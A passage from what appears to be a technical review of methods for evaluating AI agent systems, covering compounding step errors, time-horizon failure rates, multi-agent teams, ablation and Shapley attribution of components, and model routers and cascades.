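The series rule also assumes that a step's chance of success doesn't depend on earlier steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model has a list of words, each with a number. At every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

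All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. A model that stayed 99% accurate on every turn would have a better than even chance of completing 68 turns without a mistake. The best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models were much more accurate when they only looked up numbers or only added them, so high scores on the two operations did not guarantee a long run of correct totals.

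To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with right or wrong ones. When all the earlier answers were right, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the number of wrong answers rose, so a model's earlier mistakes evidently made it more likely to make others.

This effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier turns from the context also helped, but telling a model to check its answers helped only partly.

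In the screening procedure above, each step is tested with correct results supplied for the earlier steps, but in a real run those earlier results may contain errors. For a model that doesn't reason first, multiplying the step success rates measured this way can therefore overestimate how often the whole system succeeds. The problem is probably smaller for current reasoning models, although the evidence comes from keeping a running total, which is far simpler than most agent tasks.

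### Failure rates on longer tasks

Most real tasks don't divide into steps that anyone can count. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by the time a person needs and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. This is the series rule with very small steps. If *h* is METR's 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

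2^(−*t*/*h*).

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The formula fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, though it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. It predicts that the task length for 80% success is 0.32 times the length for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is 19 minutes, while METR's estimate is 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

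In February 2026 he withdrew the hypothesis in a post titled *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more flexible formula, 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*), in which *k* below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The best-fitting *k* was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was 0.37 for people.

The difference is large for tasks far from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 0.4% chance of completing an eight-hour task, while *k* = 0.6 gives 9%. For a six-minute task, the chances are 93% and 84%, respectively. Even the more flexible formula is uncertain at the extremes. Ord notes that the formula's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve, which fits the data slightly better.

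A failure rate that appears to fall with length across many tasks doesn't show that the rate falls within any one of them. Suppose half the tasks of each length are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for a hard one. It completes 60% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. An evaluator who assumed a single constant rate would predict 0.6⁴, or 13%, for the four-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to fall with length only because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

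Multiplying the average success rates of steps across tasks of mixed difficulty underestimates how many long tasks an agent can complete. This error is dangerous when the estimate is used to claim that an agent can't do something, because the agent may succeed more often than estimated.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proposes running each task more than once to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within every task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, even when some tasks are harder than others. If two successes at the one-hour task are more common than one success at the two-hour task, the failure rate rises as a task goes on.

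In METR's published runs, Zhao found no good evidence that failure rates fall within tasks. For the median model in the newer of two data releases, two successes at a one-hour task were about as likely as one success at a 95-minute task, which suggests a rising rate. The 95% confidence interval indicated a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models in that release, but for none of them when the analysis included only tasks that people had completed while being timed.

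This is a single-author preprint, and its method assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising rate could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. To distinguish this from compounding errors, someone would have to test shorter and longer versions of the same task.

The cause doesn't matter much when forecasting results for a whole benchmark, and the fitted curve is adequate near the 50% horizon. But the average curve can be badly wrong for a particular harmful task, and repeated runs of that task are much more informative.

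### Teams of agents

Several agents can divide a task between them or check one another's work, but they have to spend part of their budget on messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured when this is worthwhile. The 2026 revision of the paper covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with similar tools, prompts and computing budgets for every architecture. Besides a single agent, it tests four kinds of team:

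- *Independent* agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents message one another.

On a benchmark of financial questions, centralised teams scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, independent teams scored 17.0% and single agents 56.8%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Averaged over all benchmarks and types of team, the change was −0.3%.

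Judging by the run logs, results on the two benchmarks seem to differ because only the financial tasks divide easily among agents. A financial question can be split into regulatory filings, news and operations, which different agents can research at the same time. Crafting an item in the game means finding a recipe, placing the materials and making the item, in that order. A single agent did this in three turns, while a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. The budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, so messages between agents used up a large share of it. Teams might lose less performance with the budgets of millions of tokens that evaluators now use.

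### How errors spread in a team

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. A reader could easily take this to mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often. In fact, the figures estimate the extra work caused by failures of coordination, based on the tokens in the run logs. The effect on completed tasks is far smaller:

| Architecture | Average success | Failure rate relative to one agent | Error amplification in the logs |
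|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

(The third column is a new calculation from the second. The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio.)

Checking removes some mistakes. Factual errors fell by 22.7% on average in the three kinds of team that check work, but rose by 4.6% in independent teams. Teams also introduce new mistakes, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these coordination failures was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. An evaluator who counted only the benefit of checking would overestimate how well hybrid teams perform.

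### Predicting which team will do best

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict a configuration's score as the sum of a constant and 19 weighted terms. Ten of the terms are single inputs: the model's general capability and its square, the number of tools, the number of agents, the score of a single agent, and five measures of coordination. The coordination measures are the extra turns a team needs, how often its agents exchange messages, how much their outputs overlap, success relative to turns used, and error amplification.

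Each of the other nine terms multiplies two inputs. One multiplies the single-agent score by the number of agents and has a negative weight, so the predicted benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent's score rises.

On held-out configurations, the formula explained 37% of the variation in scores, or 41% when the capability measure came from agent tasks. A simpler formula with only capability, tools and number of agents explained 36%, so the 16 additional terms barely improved the predictions.

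The formula's individual weights are also hard to interpret. Each coordination measure has one value per architecture, which the formula uses for every benchmark, so the data can't reliably separate the measures' effects. Each benchmark has a different number of tools, so the apparent effect of tool count could come from some other difference between the six benchmarks. That effect stopped being statistically significant when the analysis allowed for similarities between configurations on the same benchmark.

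The formula worked better for choosing an architecture than for predicting its score. It identified the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a formula based on capability alone. These configurations came from benchmarks used to fit the formula.

The formula did worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which the researchers tested on a web-browsing benchmark. All three had the same general capability score, so the formula made identical predictions for them. It predicted that hybrid teams would do best, scoring 56%, but they scored 39% to 44%. The best teams were centralised or decentralised and scored 48% to 50%. Always choosing a centralised team would have given the best or joint-best score with two of the three models.

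The best-supported finding is a simpler rule that extra agents bring little benefit once a single agent scores above about 45%. The paper reports that this rule was right for 94% of 16 pairings of model and benchmark. But each score in that check came from only 20 tasks. Good luck on those tasks would raise a single agent's score and shrink the team's apparent advantage, and bad luck would do the reverse, so chance alone would produce some of this pattern. Some of the averages are also exceptions to the rule. On workplace tasks, decentralised teams beat single agents that already scored 62.9%, while on command-line tasks, centralised teams did worse than single agents that scored only 34.4%.

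### Choosing a model for each part

A developer may also use different models for different parts of a system, or *modules*, such as one that writes an answer and one that criticises it. With five modules and ten models, there are 100,000 possible assignments. If the best model for each module did not depend on the models used in the others, 50 module tests would be enough to find the best system.

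*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) relies on a similar idea. It reports that a system's performance is "often monotonic" in the performance of its modules, meaning that improving one module while leaving the others unchanged doesn't make the system worse. Its method, LLMSelector, uses a language model to estimate how well each candidate performs in each module. The resulting systems did 5% to 70% better than systems that used one model throughout. In one example, three different models answered a question with 8, 3 and −18, and copies of GPT-4o then debated these answers and chose the correct one, 3.

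Replacing a module with a better one can make a system worse, contrary to the series rule, if the module's mistakes affect how well another module works. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right and a checker notices 80% of its failures. A new model gets 95% right, but its mistakes are subtler and the checker notices only 20% of them. With one retry for each noticed failure, success on a 20-step task falls from 57% to 44%. Iyengar found that unit tests accept a larger share of wrong answers from stronger models, which suggests that real systems could have this problem.

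Mixed teams in Kim and colleagues' study show how much a module's value can depend on its partner. On the web-browsing benchmark, a centralised team of only GPT-5 agents scored 34%, and one of only Gemini 2.5 Pro agents scored 37%. A team with Gemini as the orchestrator and GPT-5 as the workers scored 17%. The two models may work badly together. Alternatively, GPT-5 may be the better orchestrator and Gemini the better worker, in which case the opposite arrangement should beat both uniform teams. The paper reports no result for that arrangement.

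Within each developer's family of models, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 2 to 5 points higher than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, which is a small gap for a benchmark of 100 tasks. The results are less clear on whether weakening the orchestrator can improve a team. Claude Sonnet 4.5 workers scored 42% with the older Sonnet 3.7 as orchestrator, but the paper gives the all-Sonnet 4.5 team's score as 43% in one place and 32% in another.

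## Attributing performance to parts by ablation, factorial and Shapley designs

Developers of a successful system usually want to know which parts contributed to its score, at least to decide which ones to keep. The standard method is *ablation*, in which they remove one part, rerun the test with everything else unchanged, and attribute the drop in the score to that part.

Another invented system has a generator that proposes answers and a checker that chooses among them. It scores 0 with neither part, 2 with the generator alone, 0 with the checker alone and 40 with both. Removing the generator lowers the score by 40 points, and removing the checker lowers it by 38. These drops sum to 78, almost twice the full system's score of 40, because each part gets credit for nearly everything the two achieve together.

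The developer could instead start from nothing, add the parts one at a time, and credit each part with the points it adds. These credits always sum to the total, but they depend on the order. If the generator comes first, it gets 2 points and the checker gets 38. If the checker comes first, it gets nothing and the generator gets 40.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, averages a part's gain over all possible orders. The generator gets (2 + 40)/2 = 21 and the checker gets (38 + 0)/2 = 19, which sum to 40. For a system of *n* parts, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, give the value of part *i* as

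φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set *S* of parts other than *i*, |S| is the number of parts in *S*, and v(S) is the system's score with only those parts present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before part *i*.

Ablation credits and Shapley values are both poor forecasts. Two other parts that scored 21 and 19 alone and 40 together would also have Shapley values of 21 and 19, so the Shapley values don't show whether the generator scores 2 or 21 alone. The ablation credits do show this, but only because the system has two parts, so removing the checker leaves the generator alone. Neither measure predicts what will happen if the developer adds a search tool or swaps in a worse checker.

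### Running every combination

A *full factorial* experiment runs every combination of parts, which takes 2ᵏ configurations for *k* parts. It directly measures the effect of adding each part to every combination of the others. The *main effect* of a part is the average score of the configurations that include it minus the average score of those that don't.

Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, ran all eight combinations of three tools for an agent based on GPT-5.2. The agent translated the statements of 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean. Its tools were error messages from the Lean compiler, a search of Lean's library of definitions, and drafts from a small specialised model. These are the percentages of translations that compiled and that two language models judged faithful:

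| | Neither search nor drafts | Search | Drafts | Search and drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without compiler messages | 19.8 | 33.0 | 24.5 | 36.0 |
| With compiler messages | 61.3 | 62.0 | 58.8 | 60.5 |

The paper reports the main effects, and the same eight scores give the credits that the other designs would have produced, in percentage points:

| Tool | Added to nothing | Removed from full system | Main effect | Shapley value |
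|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler messages | 41.5 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 32.5 |
| Search | 13.3 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Drafts | 4.8 | −1.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The ablation credits sum to about 25 points, although the three tools together added 41. Search and compiler messages overlap, since either can reveal that the agent has used a definition that doesn't exist, so removing one lowers performance less while the other is still there. The generator and checker depended on each other, and their ablation credits summed to more than their combined gain. Comparing the sum of the ablation credits with the total gain is therefore an easy way to see whether a system's parts mostly replace or mostly depend on one another.

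Search is almost useless in this system, but not in one without a compiler. An evaluator with only the ablation results would miss this difference. The 13-point figure may overstate the gain from search, however, because the configuration with no tools made a single attempt without an agent loop, so the first tool's gain includes the gain from the loop.

The last two columns differ only in how they weight the sets of other parts. The main effect weights every set equally, while the Shapley value gives extra weight to the smallest and largest sets.

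### Running a chosen share

A *fractional factorial* experiment runs only some of the combinations, chosen so that each part is present in half of them. This saves runs but makes some effects indistinguishable from one another. Suppose a system scores 40 when it includes both B and C and 0 otherwise, and a third part, A, has no effect. An evaluator who runs only four combinations (no parts, A with B, A with C, and B with C) gets scores of 0, 0, 0 and 40. The combinations with A average 0 and those without it average 20, so A appears to lower the score by 20 points, although the difference is due to the interaction between B and C.

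Statisticians grade these designs by *resolution*. A resolution III design, like the one above, cannot always separate a part's main effect from an interaction between two others. Resolution IV separates main effects from pairwise interactions, but not all pairwise interactions from each other. Resolution V separates those too, provided that interactions among three or more parts are negligible. Credits depend on the same kind of assumption. *MemTrial* (2026) studied an investment agent using half of the 16 combinations of four factors. Its main effects equal the *Banzhaf value*, which is similar to the Shapley value but weights all combinations of the other parts equally, only if certain three-part interactions are negligible.

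Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used a resolution IV design to test an agent that writes input files for GEOS, a simulator of underground physics. They ran Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash and added four parts: a documentation search, a validator the agent could call, the same validation enforced before the agent could finish, and a short sheet of notes. They chose a factorial design because an ablation could miss two parts that help only in combination. They ran eight of the 16 possible combinations three times on each of 17 tasks and scored the files from 0 to 1 by similarity to a reference.

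Search lowered the score by 0.037, and the other main effects were all 0.011 or smaller. One pairwise estimate, −0.010, was about as large as those. It could reflect a negative interaction between search and enforced validation or one between the callable validator and the notes, which this design can't separate.

Ho and colleagues then ran the skipped combination that looked best, which had everything except search. Adding up the main effects they had estimated predicts a score of 0.923 for this combination and 0.911 for the bare agent. The actual scores were 0.911 and 0.910, so the predicted gain did not appear, although the prediction error is small enough to be due to chance.

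Adding both kinds of validation raised the bare agent's score by only 0.007 on these tasks. On ten harder tasks it raised the score by 0.061, mainly because the bare agent sometimes returned an unusable file and scored zero. The effects measured on tasks where the agent already did well did little to predict this larger gain.

### Five components in 32 combinations

*More Is Not Always Better* tested 32 combinations of planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a block of text added to the prompt. The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles.

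Tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177, or 70% of the summed magnitudes of all five values. Tool use's value exceeds the full system's gain over the bare model, 0.163, because planning (−0.029) and memory (−0.016) had negative values. But the tool-use block included the command for submitting an answer, so part of its value comes from letting the model submit an answer at all.

Over ten runs, the agent with only tool use scored 0.233, 32% higher than the 0.177 scored by the agent with all five components. The tool-only agent scored higher in eight of the ten runs. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best smaller set of components beat the full set by 19%, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 there was almost no gap. The tests with these larger models were not repeated, so the 19% gap could be due to chance.

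The best combination of components also changed with the task. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, tool use with structured reasoning and reflection scored 0.43 in a single run, compared with 0.24 for all five components and 0.22 for tool use alone.

### A good fit with changing signs

A formula that adds the five components' main effects explains 92% of the variation in the 32 HotpotQA scores. So good a fit is odd if, as the paper emphasises, a component's effect often changes sign depending on which other components are present. For example, adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094.

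New calculations from the published scores suggest two explanations. The first is that whether an agent uses tools accounts for 86% of the variation by itself. The other four main effects explain only about 39% of the rest. A developer choosing among agents that all use tools cares only about that remainder, for which the formula is much less reliable than 92% suggests.

The second explanation is noise. The 32 scores come from one run, and the paper gives ten-run averages for 11 of the configurations. Five of them show how far the scores moved:

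| Configuration | First run | Formula fitted to first run | Ten-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.222 | 0.233 |
| Tool use, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| All except memory | 0.254 | 0.206 | 0.170 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.177 |
| Tool use, memory | 0.180 | 0.202 | 0.227 |

Across all 11 configurations, the first score differed from the ten-run average by 0.034 on average, while the formula's estimate differed by 0.020. The formula was more accurate than a single run because it used scores from all 32 configurations, which averages out some of the luck.

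The gain in the structured reasoning example mostly disappears on replication. Structured reasoning seemed to add 0.094 in the configuration with everything except memory, but that configuration's score fell from 0.254 to 0.170 on replication, only 0.010 above the single-run score of the same configuration without structured reasoning. The paper reports that none of its 20 largest reversals is statistically significant on its own after correcting for the number of comparisons.

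An ablation based on the first run would also have wrongly suggested dropping memory. In that run, removing memory from the full system raised the score from 0.210 to 0.254, but over ten runs, removing it lowered the score slightly, from 0.177 to 0.170.

Some effects probably depend on context. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.040 over ten runs, more than chance would explain, but raised the 70B model's score by 0.072 in its single run. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) cites a study of four changes to a coding scaffold, in which the scaffold solved more hard tasks with the memory changes alone than with all four changes together.

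### Replacing a part instead of removing it

Some parts can't be removed without breaking the system. Yang and colleagues therefore kept four modules in place (planning, reasoning, action and reflection) and changed the model that ran each one. Each module used either Llama-3-8B, as a weak default, or the model under test, which gives 16 combinations. They tested nine models this way on seven kinds of task. A module's Shapley value in this design is the gain from running it with a better model, so it does not show whether the system needs the module.

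The gain from using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one module depended heavily on the other modules. On algebra problems, using it only for planning lowered the success rate from 21.6% to 18.4%. Using it for both planning and action raised the rate to 63.2%, and using it for reasoning as well raised the rate to 78.0%.

Yang and colleagues also used the Shapley values to choose a mix of models for each kind of task. They present the results as evidence that the values predict performance. One can test this by adding the highest value for each module to the all-Llama score, assuming that the mixes were chosen that way:

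| Task | Best single model | Forecast for the mix | Score of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 37.5% | 63% | 43.3% |
| Navigation planning | 71.9% | 79% | 74.4% |
| Ticket ordering | 62.9% | 96% | 67.2% |
| Mathematics | 86.6% | 96% | 83.8% |
| Theorem proving | 85.3% | 87% | 86.8% |

On the other two tasks, the mix scored the same as Claude alone. The mixes beat the best single model on four of these five tasks, so the values have some use for choosing models. In mathematics, though, Qwen2.5-32B alone did better than the mix, and three of the forecasts were 12 to 29 points too high. Each value was measured with only the tested model and Llama in the system, so the data did not show how two strong models would work together. Picking the highest of nine noisy values also tends to select values that are high partly by chance.

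The results also depend on the choice of default model. When Yang and colleagues changed the default from Llama to GPT-3.5 Turbo on a robot task, 92% of pairs of models kept their order for reasoning, but only 58% did for reflection, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

To save money, researchers sometimes ask a language model to judge how a team of agents would have done without certain members, instead of removing them and rerunning the task. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compared the two methods. On a planning benchmark, the model's estimates were generally too high and did not reliably match the scores measured after real removal.

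The score that Shapley values divide among the parts also needs checking. *AgentSHAP* (2025) calculates Shapley values for an agent's tools from the similarity between its answer with some of the tools and its answer with all of them. These values measure how much each tool influences the answer, so a tool that consistently led the agent to the same wrong answer could get a high value.

### Varying model and scaffold independently

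The same designs can separate a model's effect from its scaffold's, but many published comparisons are not set up to do it. Baltes and Treude examined 226 experiments comparing scaffolds or their settings in peer-reviewed papers on coding agents. In 115 of them, at least one comparison changed the model together with the scaffold, and 35 experiments never changed the scaffold alone. (Language models did most of the annotation.)

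Ríos-García and colleagues avoided this problem in Corral, their framework for evaluating scientific agents. They ran three models in each of two scaffolds across eight scientific domains, with the same tools throughout. Scores varied more between models than between scaffolds in nearly every environment.

The scaffold's 1.5% share of the explained variance could also hide an interaction between scaffold and model. As the paper describes it, the underlying formula assigns each scaffold the same effect on every model, so a scaffold that helped one model and hurt another equally would seem to have no effect.

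In a second experiment in Corral, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents much stronger help by starting them partway through an earlier successful run. For routine workflows such as training a machine-learning model, one or two steps from that run were enough to beat the usual success rate. For identifying unknown chemicals and planning syntheses, agents improved only when they received almost the whole run. This suggests that guidance alone would not have helped these models enough to succeed on the harder tasks, and it is better evidence for that than the variance shares are.

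### Which design to use at which budget

For a system with five removable parts, the options are roughly these:

| Configurations | Design | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bare and full system | Do the parts help as a set? |
| 6 | Ablation | What does each part add to this particular system? |
| 12 | Ablation, plus each part alone | Which parts seem to depend on the others? |
| 16 | Resolution V fraction | What are the average effects and pairwise interactions? |
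| 32 | Full factorial | How does each part do in every context? |

An evaluator can decide what to cut from a finished product by testing six configurations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that changing one factor at a time is usually enough to find the first unsupported claim about a part. The results apply only to the system as built. If retrieval helps only when a summariser shortens its output, ablating retrieval measures its value with that summariser present.

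Adding each part alone brings the total to 12 and shows which ablation results to distrust. *Beyond the Model* (2026) added each component on its own to a light scaffold and found that context compression lowered Qwen3.7-Max's score on a programming benchmark by 4.9 points. A system with more components that fills its context sooner might need compression, but only removing compression from that system would show this.

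With three parts, ablation plus each part alone covers all eight combinations, so a full factorial needs no extra runs. With four, it takes 16 configurations and is usually worth running. With five, half the combinations may be enough. Baltes and Treude plan to test 16 of the 32 combinations of five extensions to the PI scaffold. In a design like theirs, an interaction among three parts cannot be distinguished from an interaction between the other two. In the HotpotQA data, either half of the 32 configurations gives all five main effects the same sign as the full set. The estimated effect of tool use is 0.158 or 0.165, depending on the half, compared with 0.162 in the full set. The estimate for planning is less stable, at −0.051 or −0.016.

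Factorial designs also use repeated runs more efficiently. With 192 runs, an ablation of five parts gives each of its six configurations 32 runs, so each comparison is between two sets of 32 runs. A full factorial gives each configuration only six runs, but each main effect compares two sets of 96 runs. If scores are equally noisy in every configuration, the ablation's standard errors are about 1.7 times as large as the factorial's.

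An ablation may show that several parts matter without showing how they rank. In *YouRA* (2026), removing any one of four components from a research agent significantly lowered its score across 30 matched comparisons, but the differences between the four drops were too uncertain to say which component mattered most.

Shapley values can be calculated from a completed full factorial without further runs, and they are useful when the credits assigned to the parts must sum to the total. An agent with 20 tools has over a million combinations, so in practice the values must be estimated from a sample, as *AgentSHAP* does. For forecasting, the table of scores is more useful than any set of credits. An evaluator should also hold out at least one combination, forecast its score from the others and then run it, which Ho and colleagues' extra configuration makes possible. A claim that a system is unable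 to do something depends on finding the strongest combination, which requires a different choice of tests.

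## Predicting routers, cascades and mixtures of different models

A system can also combine complete models, often from different developers. A *router* reads each query and sends it to one of the models. A *cascade* asks a cheap model first and turns to a more expensive one only if the cheap model's answer looks doubtful. A *mixture* collects answers from several models and combines them, either by a vote or by having a model choose among them or write a new answer. (The teams of agents described earlier usually divide a task between them, whereas here each model attempts all of it.)

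Routers, cascades and mixtures can all outscore the best model they contain. A router does so if it sends questions that the best model would get wrong to a usually weaker model that gets them right. A cascade does so if it keeps its cheaper model's correct answers to such questions. A mixture can outvote one model's mistakes, or assemble an answer that no single model gave. The size of the gain depends on which tasks each model solves, so average scores are not enough to predict it.

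### What the models solve between them

Suppose two models each solve 60% of a set of tasks. If they solve the same tasks, they solve 60% between them. If their successes are independent, both fail on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of tasks, so at least one succeeds on 84%. If they never fail on the same task, they solve 100% between them. In general, the share of tasks that at least one model solves, or the *union*, is at least the best model's score and at most the sum of all the scores, capped at 100%. As with the geometry engine and Wu's method, the union's place in this range can be found only from task-by-task results.

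A router can score no higher than the union, the share of tasks that at least one model solves. A perfect router, called an *oracle*, reaches this ceiling because it always picks a model that succeeds, if there is one. A real router has to choose before the results are known. Suppose two models solve the same 40% of tasks, each solves another 20% alone, and neither solves the remaining 20%. The router's choice matters only on the 40% of tasks that exactly one model solves. If it picks the right model on half of those, it scores 60%, the same as either model alone. If it picks the right model on three-quarters of them, it scores 70%, and a perfect router scores 80%.

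A router must be more accurate to be useful when one model is stronger than the other. Suppose both models solve 40% of tasks, only model A solves another 30%, and only model B solves another 10%. Always choosing A scores 70%. A router that picks the right model on 70% of the tasks where their results differ scores 68%, so the developer would do better without it.

The additive formula, ability minus difficulty, can't predict a gain in accuracy from routing. It gives the stronger model a higher chance of success on every task, so the best router would always choose that model. Routing can improve on the stronger model only if the weaker one is more likely to succeed on some tasks, and the formula leaves out this interaction between models and tasks.

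A claim that a system can't do something also depends on how much its models' successes overlap. If two models each solve 15% of the proxy tasks for a harmful one, they could solve anything from 15% to 30% between them. More generally, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse combinations of models even when each model is safe by itself.

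### Luck in the ceiling

The union of two models' successes, meaning the share of tasks that at least one of them solves, is usually too high a ceiling for a router when it is calculated from one run of each model. If two models each have an independent 60% chance of success on every task, at least one of them will succeed on about 84% of tasks. But a router that has to choose before seeing the answers will score 60% on average, because neither model suits any task better than the other. Running one of the models twice would also give a union of 84%.

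Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, tried to remove this luck. They ran 21 models ten times on each question of 16 benchmarks and estimated each model's true chance of success on each question. The best single model for each benchmark averaged 82.4%, and a router that always picked the model most likely to succeed would average 88.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the two figures are 40.8% and 49.0%. Without the correction, estimates for this router were up to 8.7% too high, even with ten runs.

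The 82% in the paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", is the reduction in errors when a free and perfect judge picks the best of many answers after all the models have run. Without the judge, the reported reduction is 54%, but that is the average of the percentage reductions on each benchmark, and the best model had almost solved several of the benchmarks. The average error rate falls from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%. Most of the authors work at Martian, a company that sells routing.

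Sampling noise can account for most of the gap between an oracle and a single model. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained one vision-language model five times with different random seeds. By their measure, an oracle choosing among the five copies seemed to be 0.113 better than a single copy, but sampling noise could explain 0.096 of that.

An evaluator can test for luck by choosing the best model for each task from one set of runs and scoring those choices on another set. When *VidRouteBench* (2026) did this for video generation, 47% of the apparent gain remained. The same analysis found almost no predictable specialisation among twelve closed models on RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers. The paper suggests that the video results were better because the choices included cheap and expensive settings, and the prompt helps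 predict whether a cheap setting will be good enough.

On multiple-choice questions, a model that doesn't know the answer may still guess it. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) reports that the best of eight small models scored 60.7% on a sample from MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, while at least one of the eight was right on 91.3% of the questions. The paper shows that this gap is too large to come from the choice of questions. But if all eight models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 90% of the questions, since the chance that all of them miss is 0.75⁸, or 10%. Much of the gap could therefore come from correct guesses that no router can predict. Repeated runs don't reveal these guesses if the model gives the same one every time.

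### How much routers recover

*RouteLLM* (2024) introduced a router that chooses between a strong model and a weak one. It predicts from the question alone how likely the strong model is to give the better answer, and uses that model if the probability is above a threshold. The router's developers trained it on 80,000 comparisons of answers from Chatbot Arena and 120,000 synthetic examples, according to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025). Fowler and colleagues say it cut costs by up to half.

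*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested RouteLLM and several other routers on ten datasets. The full pool contained 13 leading models from 2025, but RouteLLM chose only between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B.

| System | Average score | Cost relative to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.7 | 6% |
| GPT-5, the best single model | 66.0 | 100% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7 | 89% |
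| Avengers-Pro, the best router | 68.6 | 98% |
| Best model for each dataset | 69.2 | 101% |
| Oracle | 85.7 | 18% |

Avengers-Pro sorts past questions into 64 clusters by similarity and sends each new question to the model with the best record on its cluster. The oracle picks the cheapest model that answers each question correctly, which keeps its cost low. Avengers-Pro closed 2.6 points of the 19.7-point gap between GPT-5 and the oracle, or 13%. With a separate pool of 20 small open models, the best router closed 17% of the corresponding gap.

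All of RouteLLM's net gain over GPT-5 came from two datasets on which Qwen3-235B outscored GPT-5. On the other eight, RouteLLM's scores were within about half a point of GPT-5's. A developer who knew only each model's average on each dataset, and assumed that a router would learn to tell the datasets apart, would have forecast 69.2 for the full pool, close to the best router's 68.6. The forecast for the small models was also close, at 73.1 compared with 71.9. This method might be less accurate for ordinary users' questions, which don't fall as neatly into categories.

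Not every router beat the best single model. The commercial router OpenRouter averaged 49.7 on nine of the datasets, while GPT-5, one of the many models it could choose, averaged 65.6 on its own. Requests that still failed after ten retries counted as wrong, which may explain part of the gap.

Other studies found similarly small gains. The best router that Shihab and colleagues tested recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap on their four benchmarks, or 1.4 to 2.6 points. With only 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, they could not rule out that the gain was zero.

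*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Even the best fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of the oracle. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and a simple method that looks up the most similar past questions was within 0.4 points of the best on every benchmark.

Lu and colleagues attribute this plateau to routers tending to pick models that are strong overall. Depending on the benchmark, questions that only a few models could answer made up 9% to 43% of the total but 53% to 81% of the gap. Using ten times as much training data and larger, fully trained text encoders improved eight routers by an average of only 1.24 points. When the team judged each model by the majority of ten answers, 93% of the gap on one benchmark remained, so luck was not the main cause.

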